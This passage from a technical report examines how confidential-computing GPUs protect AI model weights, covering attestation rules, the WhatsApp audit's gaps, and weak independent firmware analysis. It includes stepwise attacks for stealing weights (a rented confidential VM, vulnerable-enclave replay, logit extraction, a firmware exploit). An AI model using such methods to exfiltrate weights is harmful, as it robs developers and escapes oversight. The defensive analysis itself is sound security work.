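Suppose an attacker has copied the encrypted 70 GB file, and the developer's rule is to release the key to any machine with a genuine NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode. The attacker can get the model without breaking anything:

1. They rent a server with an H100 and turn on confidential mode.
2. They start a confidential VM with their own copy of Linux, on which they are the administrator.
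3. The VM requests the key and answers the challenge with a valid report from its GPU.
4. The key manager sends the key. The attacker logs in, decrypts the file and copies the weights out.

Intel tells customers that checking only the GPU is not a complete solution. The rule has to specify which software the VM is running, because requiring a genuine CPU with memory encryption on wouldn't exclude the attacker's VM.

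An audit of a WhatsApp service shows how easily developers leave out parts of such a rule. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes the service, which runs AI on users' messages in confidential VMs, with AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, reports that its audit before launch found 28 problems, eight of them serious. The company's *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2026) lists them all. According to heise online's *Writing Help*, the system at first had no security checks on its GPUs. The audit was about the privacy of messages, but a key manager with the same gaps could release a model's key to the wrong machine.

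| What the rule for the 70 GB model should require | What could happen without it | Gap in WhatsApp's system before launch |
|---|---|---|
| An approved launch measurement, covering the VM's firmware, kernel, start-up settings and disk | The attacker starts their own software | Some settings loaded after the measurement |
| A VM policy that forbids debugging | The host reads the VM's memory through a debugging feature | The client didn't enforce every available policy protection |
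| Recent CPU firmware, confirmed by the CPU's certificate | The attacker uses a CPU with a known flaw | The client didn't compare the version with the certificate |
| A CPU on the developer's list | The attacker forges a report with a key from another CPU | Any suitable AMD CPU could pass |
| Approved GPU firmware, with full confidential mode on | The VM sends the weights to a GPU with weaker protection | No GPU checks at first |
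| The key manager's nonce and the VM's public key in the CPU report | The attacker replays an old report or substitutes their own public key | No guarantee that reports were fresh |

A correct measurement is not enough if the VM later reads unmeasured data from the host. WhatsApp's VMs loaded configuration files with environment variables, which are named settings that programs read when they start. On Linux, one such variable can make a program load an extra library. A host that could set it could run its own code inside the VM without changing the measurement, and that code could copy the file key. The developer should put these settings in the measured image, or have the VM accept only a short list of harmless ones.

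CyberInsider's *WhatsApp private inference pre launch audit uncovered critical flaws* (2026) reports that Meta addressed all the problems before release, but heise online reports that Meta addressed only most of the critical ones.

The developer also has to remove old VM images from the key-release rule, just as it has to reject old GPU firmware. Otherwise an attacker can start an image with a known flaw, wait for it to receive the key, and exploit the flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". Installing the fixed image on every server doesn't prevent this attack, because the attacker chooses which image to start.

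NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* recommends using a harmless key to test the key manager's rule for releasing keys. The key manager should release the key to the approved VM but refuse if the tester changes the image, the number of virtual CPUs or the GPU's mode.

### Remote logins and altered builds

Weights can leak through software included in an approved VM image. If the image includes SSH, the standard program for remote login, the VM still passes attestation, and anyone with administrator credentials can log in and copy the weights. NVIDIA's design therefore disables SSH and interactive login and limits the image to what the model server needs. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* also specifies no administrator command line.

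This makes repairs harder, since an engineer can't log in to find out why a server is failing. NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* explains that in an emergency, the operator can restart or replace the VM but can't log in or get the key. If the repair changes a measured component, the key manager withholds the key until someone reviews and approves the new measurement. Engineers would have to reproduce many faults on a separate machine with a public model.

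An intruder who controls the computer that builds the image can add malicious code before anyone measures it. The developer would then approve the altered image's measurement. A *reproducible build* helps because the same source code always produces exactly the same file, so two teams can build the image on separate computers and compare hashes. If the hashes differ, something went wrong. Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp's image wasn't reproducible, which made outside review harder.

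Matching builds don't prove that the source code is safe. If both teams download the same library with a hidden backdoor, their hashes will still match. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend starting from an empty image and adding only the libraries that the server needs.

### Flaws in the model server

The model server reads requests from strangers and has access to the weights. A bug in the code that interprets requests may let a malicious user run commands inside the VM. The encryption doesn't stop those commands, because they come from the program that is supposed to use the weights.

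Model files can also contain malicious code. Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp's servers loaded models from pickle files, a Python format that can run code when loaded. A developer can avoid this risk by using a format that stores only numbers, and can sign the file so that the server can reject altered copies.

A limit on outgoing data would slow this thief, as it would a malicious researcher. Copying a 70 GB model over a connection of one gigabit per second takes a little over nine minutes. But a server that writes 50 tokens a second for each of 100 users sends only about 20 kilobytes of text a second. If a gateway limited the server to that rate, copying the model would take about 40 days.

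NVIDIA's template also blocks most outgoing connections, but it makes the platform operator and its security team responsible for the network. The block can stop an outside user who breaks into the server from sending the weights out, but not the hospital in the running example, which would control the firewall. The VM itself should therefore have as few connections as possible. According to heise online, the security company NCC Group found unnecessary network interfaces in WhatsApp's VMs that a compromised host could have used to take data out.

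### Developer mode, crash dumps and checkpoints

A server in the GPU's developer mode, CC-DevTools, can look as if it is working normally. In the forum thread *Is "CC mode = on" available?*, a customer pointed out that the example in NVIDIA's deployment guide turned on developer mode and asked whether full mode was available. Full mode was available, but someone who copied the example without noticing that it used developer mode would have left the performance counters open.

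According to NVIDIA's release notes for the first general release, developer mode sets the GPU's ready state automatically, so the GPU accepts work without attestation. A properly configured key manager would still withhold the key, because attestation fails in this mode. However, real weights could still leak if an engineer skips the key manager during a test and loads them from an unencrypted file. Using a public model for tests avoids this risk.

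The CPU side can have a debug mode too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if a protected program can decrypt the weights in debug mode, an attacker can probably decrypt them outside the protected environment.

Crash dumps can expose weights even when every protection on the server is on. When a program crashes, Linux can save its memory to a file for debugging. If the model server crashes while loading the model, that file may contain the key and a large part of the weights. The host can read the file if the VM saves it to an unencrypted disk. The developer can turn dumps off, or keep them in the VM's private memory, where NVIDIA's template puts temporary model files.

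Ordinary logs are too small to hold the model, but a coding mistake could write the key that decrypts the model file to a log. NVIDIA makes the developer responsible for keeping secrets out of debugging records, while the operator decides whether to collect those records.

If the VM also fine-tunes the model, it will save *checkpoints*, complete copies of the weights from which training can resume after a failure. The VM has to encrypt each checkpoint before writing it to the host's disk. But Trail of Bits found that attackers with access to the disks could extract secret data from several confidential computing systems that used LUKS2, the usual Linux disk encryption. Encrypting and signing each checkpoint separately would protect it even if the disk encryption failed.

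### Copying the model through its answers

A competitor can collect a model's answers and train another model to imitate them, a method called *distillation*. The new model has different weights and may be worse, but it can save the competitor much of the original development cost. Confidential mode can't prevent this, because the VM has to send answers to users. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say the developer must defend a deployed model against extraction, but they don't propose any defences.

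Rate limits slow the collection of answers. At one million tokens per account per day, collecting a billion tokens would take almost three years with one account but a day with 1,000 accounts. The limit therefore has to apply to each verified customer rather than each account.

A server that returns scores for every possible next token gives away much of the last layer, as unencrypted NVLink traffic can. The layer multiplies its activations **a** by a matrix of weights *W* to get the scores **s**:

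**s** = *W***a**

Every list of scores is therefore a weighted sum of the 8,192 columns of *W*. If an attacker collects 10,000 lists, at most 8,192 of them can be independent, which reveals the width of the model. With enough independent lists, the attacker also recovers *W*, but with its columns mixed by an unknown 8,192-by-8,192 matrix. Returning only the chosen token, or the scores of a few likely ones, makes the calculation much harder.

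Rate limits are difficult to enforce when the VM runs in the hospital. If the VM keeps its count of answers on the hospital's disk, the hospital can reset the count by restoring an old copy of the disk and restarting the VM. The developer could instead keep the count on its own server and have the VM stop when it can't reach that server.

Protecting users' privacy also makes copying harder to detect, because a developer that can't read the prompts can't look for suspicious patterns in them. The developer could run a detector inside the VM that sends out only warnings, but users would then have to trust the detector.

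### What developers promise about weights

Most large deployments on NVIDIA's confidential GPUs come with a promise to protect users' data. Cohere's *Security Model* describes a service in which neither Cohere nor the cloud company can read prompts or answers. Cohere publishes the software images and uses a reproducible build so customers can check this, but it doesn't promise to keep weights secret.

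Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud in June 2026, using NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists requirements that mainly protect users, such as not keeping their data after a request. One of them, a ban on privileged access to running machines, should also make it harder for staff to copy weights.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that protecting weights and protecting prompts require separate designs. A service could protect every prompt and still load its model from an unencrypted file that the host can copy.

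In its 2024 post, which was mainly about weights, OpenAI proposed keeping them encrypted until they reach the GPU and letting only authorised GPUs decrypt them, but it called the technology "still nascent". According to its job advertisement for a *Hardware Platform Security Architect*, OpenAI now has a security team whose work includes GPU confidential computing. It isn't clear from the advertisement whether OpenAI's models run in confidential mode.

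Companies that install models on customers' premises make the clearest promises about weights. NVIDIA says that Dell and SpaceXAI use Blackwell's confidential mode to protect both proprietary weights and customers' data, and that Deepgram and Fortanix do the same for speech models. In its short descriptions, NVIDIA doesn't give the release rules or say who can change them, so a developer considering a similar setup would have to ask.

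## How much independent security analysis exists, compared with CPU enclaves?

NVIDIA's GPU confidential mode has received far less independent security analysis than its CPU counterparts. Only three published outside studies seem to bear directly on it, and none of the researchers could read the GPU's firmware. Google and Microsoft have reviewed AMD's and Intel's protections four times with access to the chip makers' source code, and academics have published more than a dozen attacks. A CPU enclave is strictly a single protected program, as in SGX, but confidential VMs are a fairer comparison because the GPU's mode depends on them.

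### Outside studies of the GPU's confidential mode

Gu and colleagues did the broadest study. They controlled a whole server with eight H100s, so they could act as the hostile host. They worked from NVIDIA's white papers, its patents, a forum post by one of its engineers and the open part of the driver. Their machine didn't support several GPUs in one VM, and they tested drivers 550 and 570, so their findings on the six data paths don't cover NVLink or later drivers.

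CENSUS tested attestation as a customer, on a VM rented through Google Cloud's private preview programme. It had no control over the hypervisor, so it couldn't test the attacks a dishonest operator would try.

TEE.fail passed off a GPU report from another machine as its own, as Goodin describes. This exposed a gap in attestation but required no attack on the GPU, so it did not test the GPU's memory protection.

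Some related work doesn't quite qualify as independent security analysis of NVIDIA's GPUs. The audits of WhatsApp's AI service were mainly about Meta's software. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) demonstrates how a compromise of AI infrastructure could affect a model unnoticed, but NVIDIA was a partner in the work. Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* announces that the H100 passed Level 2 of FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules. For that validation, a laboratory checks things like whether the encryption produces correct results, but it doesn't spend months looking for a way around the PCIe firewall.

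Researchers have studied speed much more than security. About a dozen papers measure or improve the performance of confidential mode, and most of them assume the protection works. Yin and Wang are a partial exception. They explain that the operator of a B300 server can divide its GPUs into groups of one, two, four or eight for different confidential VMs, which then share the same NVSwitch chips. A customer can check the GPU's mode and whether the links are healthy, but attestation doesn't yet cover the program that sets up the switches (the Fabric Manager) or the routes it configures. If NVLink encryption works, a wrong route should deliver only unreadable data, but no outsider seems to have tested that.

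Researchers do study the security of NVIDIA's chips more generally. Researchers at several universities developed the Rowhammer and timing attacks on GPUs, and *PAGE404* (2026) adds side channels on Grace Hopper, which combines a Hopper GPU with an NVIDIA CPU. An attacker in one MIG partition could monitor programs in another because both partitions used the same hardware to move memory pages. MIG doesn't appear to work in confidential mode, so this attack doesn't test that mode either.

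### What NVIDIA's own bulletins add

NVIDIA regularly announces flaws in its drivers and server firmware. These are the ones that matter most here:

- February 2025: the two firmware flaws in eight-GPU Hopper servers, the worse one rated 8.1 out of 10.
- August 2025: an attacker could make the kernel driver access memory outside its permitted bounds. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23277* (2025) rates this 7.3.
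- October 2025: six flaws, according to NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025), including one that let a malicious VM attack the host program for sharing GPUs.
- May 2026: 14 flaws. TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* gives the worst one, CVE-2026-24187, a score of 8.8. The driver could go on using memory after releasing it, which might let an attacker run code.

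OSG's *HIGH NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers Multiple Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists Linux driver branches 535, 580 and 595 as affected by the May flaws. Customers were running confidential mode on two of those branches. The same round of updates covered TensorRT-LLM and Triton, two NVIDIA programs for serving models.

An attacker usually needs to run code inside the confidential VM to exploit a driver flaw, so these flaws matter most to a developer who runs a researcher's code there or whose model server has a bug of its own. None of the flaws above is described as letting the host read protected GPU memory.

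NVIDIA has also warned that permanently turning off a faulty memory channel on a Hopper GPU changes the GPU's measurements, which causes drivers before 550.127.05 to report a false attestation failure. NVIDIA reasonably says this isn't a vulnerability, but a weight owner who gets used to ignoring these failures may eventually ignore a genuine one.

### The reviews of AMD and Intel

Forshaw (2022) announced Google's review of the security processor in AMD's third-generation EPYC chips. AMD supplied source code and production samples. The reviewers found 19 issues, from misused cryptography to memory corruption in the firmware, and AMD fixed them.

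Google then spent nine months reviewing the first version of Intel TDX. *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) Security Review* (Aktas, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) covers 81 possible lines of attack and reports 10 confirmed security issues. The worst was in the code that starts TDX, which mishandled interrupts as it returned control to the host. The host could exploit this to run its own code with TDX's privileges and compromise every VM on the machine. Intel fixed the issues before the production release, so they received no CVE numbers and don't appear in CVE counts.

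Microsoft and Intel spent several months examining version 1.5 together before its release, ending with a joint hackathon. Their report lists at least six vulnerabilities.

Google reviewed the TDX module again in 2025, this time version 1.5. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Intel had added 34,862 lines of code since version 1.0, for features such as moving a running VM between servers. The review found five vulnerabilities, one of which let the hypervisor take over a confidential VM completely. With the 70 GB model, an attacker could have used it to get the file key and any weights still in the VM's memory. Intel's *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* mentions another 35 weaknesses, bugs and suggested improvements. The fixed releases are 1.5.24, 1.5.25 or 2.0.14, depending on the processor, and a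 weight owner should refuse older TDX modules.

| Study | Target | Access | What the researchers couldn't see | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues, 2025–26 | H100 confidential mode | Full control of a server, open driver code | GPU firmware, CUDA source code | Exposed control data, no weights |
| CENSUS, 2025 | Attestation of an H100 with TDX | A rented VM | The host, GPU firmware | Attestation worked, with gaps |
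| TEE.fail, 2025 | CPU keys and the link between CPU and GPU reports | Servers with a memory interposer, a borrowed GPU report | The inside of the GPU | Forged CPU reports, accepted alongside a genuine GPU report |
| Google, 2022 | AMD's security processor | Source code, production chips | Not stated in the announcement | 19 issues |
| Google, 2023 | TDX 1.0 | Source code, design documents | Test machines, microcode | 10 issues |
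| Microsoft and Intel | TDX 1.5 before release | Design and code | Not stated in Intel's announcement | At least 6 vulnerabilities |
| Google, 2026 | TDX 1.5 | Source code, a test machine | Source code of MCHECK | 5 vulnerabilities |

MCHECK is a closed-source Intel program that checks how the machine is configured before TDX starts. Aktas and colleagues warned that a flaw in it could undermine everything that starts after it. Google's reviewers couldn't read its source code in 2023 or in 2026, so independent analysis of CPU enclaves is also incomplete.

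### The academic attacks

University researchers had no such arrangement with the vendors and still broke SEV-SNP repeatedly. In each of these attacks the attacker controls the host:

| Attack | Year | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| CacheWarp | 2024 | Discards the VM's recent writes from the CPU's cache, so the VM carries on with old data |
| Heckler | 2024 | Sends the VM interrupts it doesn't expect, which change values it is using (also works on TDX) |
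| WeSee | 2024 | Fakes the signal that asks a VM to exchange data with the hypervisor, so the VM leaks or overwrites its own data |
| BadRAM | 2025 | Makes a memory module report a false size, so two addresses lead to the same place |
| RMPocalypse | 2025 | Corrupts the table of page owners while the processor is setting it up |
| Heracles | 2025 | Moves the VM's pages and compares the encrypted results to guess what they contain |
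| Fabricked | 2026 | Interferes with the connections inside the chip to defeat the table of page owners |

Fabricked is especially bad for a weight owner. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* reports that it succeeds every time and needs neither physical access nor code inside the victim's VM. It can read the VM's memory and forge attestation reports. There are also attacks on TDX, including the single-stepping attacks.

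All of this also counts against the GPU's protection, because most of the known ways to steal weights from an H100 in confidential mode work by attacking the host CPU.

### Why so few people have examined the GPU

The product's age does not explain very well why it has had less independent analysis than CPU enclaves. Intel TDX reached the market in 2023, the same year as the H100's confidential mode, and it has had three reviews with source access and a steady run of academic attacks. Researchers did have a head start on AMD's processors, which have supported encrypted VMs since 2017.

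Access to the code explains more of the difference in independent analysis. After the 2023 review, Intel published the source code of the components Google had examined, and the version 1.5 code was already public when Google began its later review. NVIDIA keeps the firmware of the GPU's engines closed and documents little of what they do, so a researcher can spend months working out how the system works before looking for flaws.

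Limited access to hardware also holds back independent analysis. The equipment for TEE.fail cost less than $1,000, and an H100 server costs far more. Renting one is cheaper, but a customer who rents a VM can't act as the hostile host. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found confidential H100s in regular service only at Microsoft's and Google's clouds, and no cloud company offering the newer B100 in that mode. It also states that the B100 encrypts its HBM, which would be a major improvement for protecting weights, but no B100 was available for its tests.

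CPU researchers can also build on each other's tools. AMD's *SNPeek* describes an open-source kit for measuring side channels on ordinary SEV-SNP servers, and SEV-Step is an earlier tool with a similar purpose. Nothing comparable seems to exist for NVIDIA's confidential computing mode.

Google examined TDX so that it could sell it to customers with some confidence. It also sells confidential H100s, so it may have reviewed them privately, and NVIDIA has presumably paid for outside testing at some point. A private review can lead to fixes, but it gives a weight owner nothing to check.

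### What older NVIDIA chips show

NVIDIA used a small processor called Falcon in these engines before moving them to RISC-V processors. vbe0201 explains in *How Not to Provide Secure Access to a Secret* that some versions of Falcon give signed code access to registers and secrets that other code can't reach. The Nintendo Switch contains one, and *Methodically Defeating Nintendo Switch Security* (2019) describes a chain of attacks that let the researchers run code in the Falcon's high-security mode.

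A more recent case involves a data-centre chip. Krohn (2026), in *FACEB13D exploit*, a talk given in Darmstadt on 13 September, showed how to unlock the CMP 170HX, a version of the A100 that NVIDIA restricted and sold for mining cryptocurrency. The attack went roughly like this:

1. NVIDIA ships each piece of the firmware in two forms, one for production and one for testing, with different keys.
2. It encrypted the Falcon code in a weak mode of AES, in which identical blocks always give identical results. The zeros that filled up the end of each section therefore showed as a repeating pattern.
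3. That gave Krohn's team a piece of encrypted data whose contents they knew, so they could check guesses at the test key. The key turned out to be a rearrangement of a well-known constant, the one that begins 0123456789ABCDEF.
4. They decrypted the test firmware and found a buffer overflow in a program called `booter_load`.
5. They used the overflow to make fragments of NVIDIA's own signed code do what they wanted.

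Cards sold with 8 or 10 GB of memory then had 64 GB and ran at full computing speed. The team didn't have to forge a signature, because the signed code had a flaw.

This attack on the A100 doesn't break Hopper. Gu and colleagues describe the H100's FSP, GSP and SEC2 as RISC-V processors, so Falcon code wouldn't run on them, and Hopper starts its firmware through the FSP. The A100 also lacks Hopper's confidential mode, so the attack didn't have to defeat it.

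I think the case still bears on Hopper, though less directly, because a card's owner did it, working at leisure on their own machine. A hospital with the developer's model in its server room is in the same position. NVIDIA also encrypts and signs Hopper's firmware, but the signature wouldn't help if one of those programs had a similar overflow that the host could reach. The timing isn't reassuring either, because this talk came six years after NVIDIA released the A100 in 2020, and Hopper's confidential mode has been in general use for less than three years.

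### Is a short list of known flaws good news?

NVIDIA's design may well give the host less to attack. CacheWarp, Heckler and WeSee all work because the hypervisor manages the processor the victim runs on. The host can't step an H100 through a program or place its own code on the GPU beside the victim's. BadRAM's tampering with a memory module also has no simple equivalent when the memory is inside the chip's package. When Gu's team scanned the GPU's registers, the firewall hid nearly all of them.

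But less sharing doesn't protect against mistakes in privileged firmware, which are mostly what the CPU reviews found. NVIDIA's firmware is also complicated, especially the GSP's. Different customers' VMs are also less separated on B300 servers than they were on Hopper, because they can share switches.

The other reading is that few people have looked, and those who did couldn't see the parts where a serious flaw would probably be. In that case, their failure to find a route to the weights is only weak evidence that the firmware is sound. To use made-up numbers, suppose two such studies would find no route 95 percent of the time if the firmware were sound, and 80 percent of the time if it had a serious flaw. Finding no route should then raise someone's confidence that the firmware is sound from 50 percent to only 54 percent.

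The CPU record also makes it likely that NVIDIA's firmware has flaws. All four CPU reviews with source access found some, at least 40 in total. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple rule for small samples, estimates the chance that the next such review would find flaws as (4 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 83 percent. This estimate is rough, because the reviews overlap and a company might not publish one that found nothing.

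Counting reported flaws is a poor way to compare products' security. Intel (2026) advertises that AMD reported 77 percent more vulnerabilities in its confidential computing firmware than Intel did from 2023 to 2025. AMD's code may be worse, people may have searched it harder, or AMD may report more of what it finds. NVIDIA's short list of reported flaws is even harder to interpret for the same reasons.

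The second interpretation seems to fit more of the evidence. The boundary between host and GPU looks well designed where outsiders have tested it, but researchers have published little analysis of the firmware behind it.

### What evidence would settle it

A published audit by reviewers with access to the FSP, GSP and SEC2 source code would help most, and NVIDIA wouldn't have to release the code publicly. NCC Group describes how this works under the Open Compute Project's S.A.F.E. framework, in which an outside company reviews a vendor's firmware and publishes a short report. The review begins with a threat model and has no pass or fail result. For weights, the threat model would have to include a host that controls resets, firmware loading and everything in shared memory. If reviewers found only minor flaws after months of work, the hopeful reading would become much more believable. A flaw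 that let the host read GPU memory would count heavily against that reading, even if NVIDIA fixed the flaw promptly.

Open firmware would help more, because researchers could re-examine it after every update without asking permission. AI tools would also make this less work than it once was. Google's team used Gemini and NotebookLM in its 2025 review of TDX, and such tools have improved a great deal since.

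NVIDIA invites outsiders to report flaws through a form and thanks them publicly, but it doesn't appear to advertise a bounty for breaking confidential mode. For a useful bounty, NVIDIA would put a file of fake weights on an H100, give researchers full control of the host, and pay anyone who recovered the file. It would need to lend out the machines, or most of the people capable of winning couldn't enter. If a large prize went unclaimed for several years, that would be decent evidence that confidential mode resists attacks from the host's software. The evidence would be stronger if researchers could also read the firmware.
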